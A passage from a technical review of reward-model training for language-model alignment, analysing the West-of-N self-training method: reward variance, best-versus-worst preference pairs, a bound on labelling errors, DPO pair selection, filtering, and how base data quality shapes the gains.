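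Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance over the training prompts. Dividing V by eight doubles this minimum time. A reward model that ranks every response correctly but gives them nearly equal scores would be perfect for best-of-N selection but would train the policy very slowly.

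Their experiment also reproduces the trade-off in the second round of West-of-N. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback and on-policy pairs from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They labelled all the pairs with another reward model, ArmoRM, as a substitute for the true preferences.

| Share of on-policy training pairs | Accuracy on off-policy pairs | Accuracy on on-policy pairs | Reward variance |
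|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

The all-on-policy model would have ranked last by a wide margin in a test on off-policy pairs, yet it was the most accurate on the responses the policy writes. An equal mixture, which West-of-N uses, gained 5.3 points on-policy and lost only 0.4 off-policy. However, the on-policy labels here were correct by construction, while labels from a West-of-N teacher contain some errors.

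In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass of reinforcement learning, compared with −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. The negative correlations may not hold generally, because the experiments included a perfectly accurate reward model with deliberately compressed scores. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Training on best-and-worst pairs might well spread out a reward model's scores, which would help PPO, but Pace and colleagues did not measure reward variance.

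Some ranking errors also matter less than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified kind of policy that wrong scores have almost no effect on training when they fall on responses the policy is very unlikely to write. This would apply to many of the mistakes a T5 reward model makes on other models' summaries. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. Shang and colleagues also built versions of accuracy that weight errors by their likely harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

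Reward models with nearly equal accuracy can even lead to opposite outcomes in training. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored within 0.6 points of each other on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. RRM-32B had more often picked the right response for a bad reason, such as its formatting. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices came with unsound reasoning, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. West-of-N's reward models output only a score, so their reasoning can't be checked this way, and testing them requires training a policy against them.

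## How the gain varies with the number of samples and the quality of the base model

West-of-N needs many responses per prompt. With two, it made the TL;DR reward model slightly worse, while with 64 it raised held-out accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. The gains also tended to be larger when the initial preference data was better, but the evidence for this is limited.

### A bound on labelling errors

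Pace and colleagues explain the role of N with a theorem. Suppose that, for any prompt and any two responses, the teacher's estimate of the probability that a rater prefers one response to the other is within ε of the true probability. Then, as N grows without limit, the probability that the West-of-N pair is in the right order is at least 1 − 2ε.

For the proof, let b and w be the responses that the teacher picks as best and worst from a pool, and let u and v be any two responses in the same pool.

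1. P\*(b ≻ w) ≥ P_θ(b ≻ w) − ε, because the teacher's error is at most ε.
2. P_θ(b ≻ w) ≥ P_θ(u ≻ v), because b and w are the pair with the highest teacher probability.
3. P_θ(u ≻ v) ≥ P\*(u ≻ v) − ε, because the teacher's error is at most ε here too.

Together these give P\*(b ≻ w) ≥ P\*(u ≻ v) − 2ε for every pair u, v in the pool. The pair on which raters agree most gives the strongest bound, M − 2ε, where M is the share of raters who agree on it. An unlimited pool eventually contains every response the policy can write. Pace and colleagues assume that raters are unanimous about some pair of these responses, so M = 1 and the bound becomes 1 − 2ε.

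In the limit, the bound guarantees that at least 90% of labels are right when ε = 0.05, but only 50% when ε = 0.25, which is no better than a coin flip.

The version with M shows why small pools do badly. If N = 2 and raters split 60 to 40 over the two responses, an ε of 0.05 gives a bound of 50%. If a pool of 64 contains a pair that splits raters 95 to 5, the same ε gives a bound of 85%.

The assumption that M reaches 1 is fairly mild. Nearly everyone would prefer a good summary to a garbled one, although a decent policy may not write a garbled one in 64 attempts. The uniform limit on the teacher's error is much harder to accept, because ε is the teacher's worst error on any pair rather than its average error. For example, a teacher might be almost perfect but give a fluent summary with an invented fact a 95% chance of being preferred, when only 20% of raters would prefer it. Then ε is at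 least 0.75 and the bound is below zero.

West-of-N also selects the pairs with the highest teacher probability, so a larger pool makes it more likely to select such mistakes. The theorem shows how a larger pool can help, but experiments are needed to establish whether it helps in practice.

### Best against worst, and two alternatives

Pace and colleagues compared West-of-N on TL;DR with plain self-training, which uses two random responses per prompt, and with pairs of the best response and a random one. The results, in percent, were:

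| Reward model | Accuracy | Accuracy, high-confidence pairs | Best-of-64 win rate, Autorater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-data baseline | 70.9 | 78.0 | 85.2 |
| With plain self-training (N = 2) | 70.2 | 76.6 | 85.0 |
| With best against random | 69.5 | 76.1 | 87.0 |
| With West-of-N | 72.5 | 79.7 | 90.4 |

Only West-of-N improved accuracy. It outperformed pairing the best response with a random one by 3.0 points in accuracy and 3.4 points in win rate. The win-rate lead was about 2.4 standard errors.

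The gap in quality within each pair cannot fully explain this order. If the teacher ranked responses perfectly, two random responses would be 33 percentile points apart on average. The best of 64 would be 49 points above a random other response, and 97 points above the worst. If the gap explained the order, best against random would have done better than plain self-training, but its accuracy was 0.7 points lower. Both that difference and the 1.8-point gain in win rate of best against random over the baseline may be noise. Alternatively, training on pairs in which the teacher's favourite always wins may help a reward model recognize top responses, which is useful for best-of-64 selection, but do little for its judgement of ordinary pairs.

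### From 2 samples to 64

Pace and colleagues also trained reward models with several values of N between 2 and 64. The synthetic pairs made the reward model worse at N = 2, but they soon improved it as N rose, and the gain kept growing. GPT-4 also judged the synthetic pairs, and it agreed with the teacher's labels more often as N rose. Eventually it agreed with them more often than it agreed with human raters on the pairs those raters were most confident about.

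The quality gap between the best and worst of N samples grows fastest when N is small. If the teacher ranks responses perfectly, the average gap is (N − 1)/(N + 1) of the full percentile range, which is 33% for N = 2, 60% for N = 4, 88% for N = 16 and 97% for N = 64. Sixteen samples would therefore give most of the separation with a quarter as many responses as 64, though an imperfect teacher may need more.

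The drawback of a larger pool is that its best and worst responses are less typical of the policy. The probability that the policy assigned to the chosen responses fell as N rose, but even at N = 64 it was orders of magnitude higher than for responses in the human dataset. In the January version, Pace and colleagues add that the best responses were consistently more likely than the worst, which suggests that the SFT model already tended to produce responses that raters like.

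A large pool could also lead to over-optimization of the teacher, if responses rank highest because of its errors. Label quality and the student's gain would then start to fall at some N. Pace and colleagues saw no downturn up to N = 64. That is reassuring for this range, but GPT-4's judgments would not reveal a decline caused by a bias it shares with the teacher, such as a preference for longer summaries. In the January version, Pace and colleagues suggest training several teachers and discarding pairs whose labels are uncertain, but they leave this for future work.

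### Fewer samples and more prompts

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find that when the teacher makes no mistakes, a larger N has two opposite effects on what a reward model can learn.

It widens the margins between scores. Let F(y) be the share of the policy's responses that are no better than y. To simplify the mathematics, Pukdee and colleagues draw the best and worst responses from separate pools. The ideal reward model then gives y the score log(P_best(y) / P_worst(y)), which is high if y turns up as the best response much more often than as the worst. For two responses y and y′, the difference between these scores grows roughly as

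N × [log(F(y) / F(y′)) + log((1 − F(y′)) / (1 − F(y)))].

For responses at the 70th and 30th percentiles, each extra sample adds about 1.7 points to the margin. A wider margin helps because a model trained on limited data can make larger scoring errors without reversing the order of the two responses.

But a larger N also reduces the variety of comparisons. In the limit, each prompt contributes only one comparison, its best response against its worst, and two reward models can rank that pair the same way but rank all the responses in between differently. Pukdee and colleagues call the relevant quantity connectivity. For best-against-worst pairs, their proven upper bound on connectivity hardly shrinks as N grows, so the evidence that connectivity declines comes from their measurements.

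One experiment tested the trade-off between the number of pairs and N, the number of responses sampled per prompt. It used prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and labels from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Training on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The larger N therefore needed a quarter as many pairs but twice as many responses (32,768 versus 16,384). With enough pairs, different values of N gave similar accuracy. A small N overtook a large one only on synthetic data, where N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 points with 131,072 pairs.

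Pukdee and colleagues advise using a large N when labels are scarce, and a small N with more prompts when labels are easy to obtain. West-of-N labels are easy to obtain, which would favour a small N. The method generated two million TL;DR summaries, 64 for each of 32,000 prompts. The same number would have given 16 for each of 128,000 prompts, and the dataset has almost that many posts. Pace and colleagues kept the number of prompts fixed, so their results do not show which split would have been better.

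The advice may not carry over, because Pukdee and colleagues treat Skywork-Reward-V2's scores as the truth in both training and testing, so their teacher is never wrong. They found that pairs at N = 2 were useful and that, given enough pairs, pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst. In West-of-N, where the teacher makes mistakes, pairs at N = 2 and best-against-random pairs both lowered accuracy. The two studies also differ in their models and data, but labelling errors are the most likely reason for the different results. If so, a large N helps West-of-N mainly by making the labels more reliable.

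On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, Pukdee and colleagues varied the share of low- and high-scoring responses in the pool. More low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy, while more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. A policy already improved through reinforcement learning probably writes fewer poor responses, which might limit later rounds of West-of-N on safety data.

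### Training the policy directly on the pairs

Best-against-worst pairs are also common in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the policy being trained and π_ref is a fixed copy of it from before training. Lowering the loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

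In this setting, a larger pool can make results worse. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama and two Mistral models on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 5 to 200 responses per prompt, as scored by an existing reward model. None of the four improved steadily with more samples, and some got worse. In a further test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. The benchmark has 805 questions, so each rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the drop from 20 to 400 samples is about two standard errors of the difference.

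The problem was mainly the choice of rejected response. Xiao and colleagues kept the best of 400 responses as the preferred one and varied the other, measuring its score in standard deviations from the average score for that prompt:

| Rejected response | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|
| Lowest-scoring | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| One below average | 48.3% |
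| Average | 48.2% |
| One above average | 42.3% |
| Two above average | 28.4% |

Pairs that were too close did worst, but the most extreme pairs also did much worse than the best ones. Xiao and colleagues then chose the rejected response from only five samples and the preferred one from a growing pool. With this change, win rates generally rose as the pool grew to 200 samples.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the harm to overfitting, because best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best policy. They also argue that as the reward scores move further apart, the loss flattens and the policy has less to learn. This second explanation is loose, because the DPO loss depends on the policy's own probabilities, not the reward model's scores.

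The result does not transfer directly to West-of-N, which uses the pairs to train a scorer. DPO gains little from making a terrible response less likely if the policy almost never writes it, while a reward model has to give low scores to bad responses whenever they appear. Half of the West-of-N student's training pairs also come from the original data, which supplies closer comparisons. Using an average response as the rejected one worked better than using the worst in DPO, but using a random response worked much worse than using the worst in West-of-N. Still, the worst of 64 responses may be more extreme than necessary for training a reward model, and Pace and colleagues did not test anything between the worst response and a random one.

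### Filtering and hard pairs

Both optional filters in West-of-N improved the TL;DR results, though Pace and colleagues show the size of the improvement only in charts. Keeping the pairs with the most confident labels raised both accuracy and the best-of-64 win rate. Dropping the pairs with the least likely responses raised accuracy less, but helped the reward model choose better responses from the policy's own pool. Summed log-probabilities are lower for long responses, so some of the second filter's effect could come from length.

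The success of the confidence filter is surprising because Stiennon and colleagues had found that removing low-confidence pairs from human data made the reward model worse. Pace and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset may have caused this, and that low-confidence pairs are still useful when people label them, because people's labels reflect the true preference more accurately than the teacher's do.

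Later evidence supports the idea that hard pairs can be valuable. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) used an existing DPO-trained model to score the pairs in four preference datasets, then trained reward models on the 10% of pairs where the preferred response had the smallest lead. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 1.3 to 4.0 points higher than with a random 10%, and 0.1 to 2.8 points higher than with a rival method that favours large margins. Training on the full dataset still gave higher accuracy in three of the four cases.

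These pairs came with labels from people or from other AI systems. Qi and colleagues rank the pairs by the signed gap, so they first select those where the scoring model's scores most strongly contradict the label. Such pairs can correct the model's mistakes. In West-of-N, the labels come from the teacher model's own scores, so they can never contradict those scores, and the label on a close pair is only the model's best guess. Keeping easy pairs therefore makes sense for self-training, although with independent labels it would discard useful information.

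On SHP, a dataset of human preferences from Reddit, accuracy fell from 70.6% with the hardest 10% of pairs to 62.8% with the hardest 5%. Wrong labels may be more common among the hardest pairs, but the smaller number of pairs could also explain the drop.

### Better base data

Pace and colleagues repeated the TL;DR experiment with purely synthetic starting data, using either RLAIF or RLCD pairs in place of human ones. West-of-N improved the reward model in every case:

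| Base data | Accuracy | High-confidence accuracy | Best-of-64, Autorater | Best-of-64, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD | 60.3 → 61.1 | 65.5 → 66.5 | 62.5 → 65.3 | 63.6 → 65.7 |
| RLAIF | 68.6 → 69.9 | 74.9 → 76.8 | 83.0 → 86.2 | 74.5 → 74.8 |
| Human (half) | 70.9 → 72.5 | 78.0 → 79.7 | 86.1 → 90.4 | 72.8 → 75.0 |

RLAIF followed by West-of-N uses no human preference labels. Compared with the human baseline trained on half the data, it was one point less accurate, but its Autorater win rate was nearly the same (86.2% against 86.1%) and its GPT-4 win rate was two points higher. It is therefore a reasonable substitute for the human baseline, but not for human data with West-of-N added.

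Pace and colleagues conclude that a better base model leads to larger gains. The accuracy gains in the table (0.8 points for RLCD, 1.3 for RLAIF and 1.6 for human data) fit this conclusion, as do the Autorater's win rates. The other two columns do not, because RLAIF had the largest gain on high-confidence pairs, and the improvement judged by GPT-4 was almost the same with the worst base data as with the best.

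The October revision plots six base datasets, adding Helpful, Harmless and UltraFeedback to the three TL;DR versions. Among the five with published accuracies, the gain tended to be larger when the baseline, trained on half the data or on synthetic data, was more accurate (correlation 0.85). The correlation falls to 0.71 without RLCD, and Harmless gained more than the human TL;DR data despite a less accurate baseline. The gains range only from 0.8 to 2.1 points, and their standard errors are probably at least 0.4, so their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

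Noise in the test labels could also explain part of the pattern. If a share q of a test set's labels is wrong at random, the measured improvement in accuracy is the true improvement multiplied by 1 − 2q. With q at 25%, a true improvement of two percentage points is measured as one. A noisy dataset such as Helpful would therefore show both a low starting accuracy and a small gain, even if West-of-N worked equally well there. The three TL;DR versions avoid this problem because they share a test set, but three results are only weak evidence of a trend.

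The theorem does not prove the claim either. It links a better teacher to more reliable labels, but a better base model also has fewer mistakes left to correct. The claim is plausible over the range tested, and it agrees with Tao and colleagues' finding that a strong existing reward model was a much better labeller than a model trained on 1,000 pairs. A direct test would train teachers on different amounts of the same human data and keep everything else fixed.

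These experiments show even less about the effect of the base model's size. Only the UltraFeedback run used the smaller Gemma 2B, and that run also differed from the others in the type of network, the prompts and the source of the labels.
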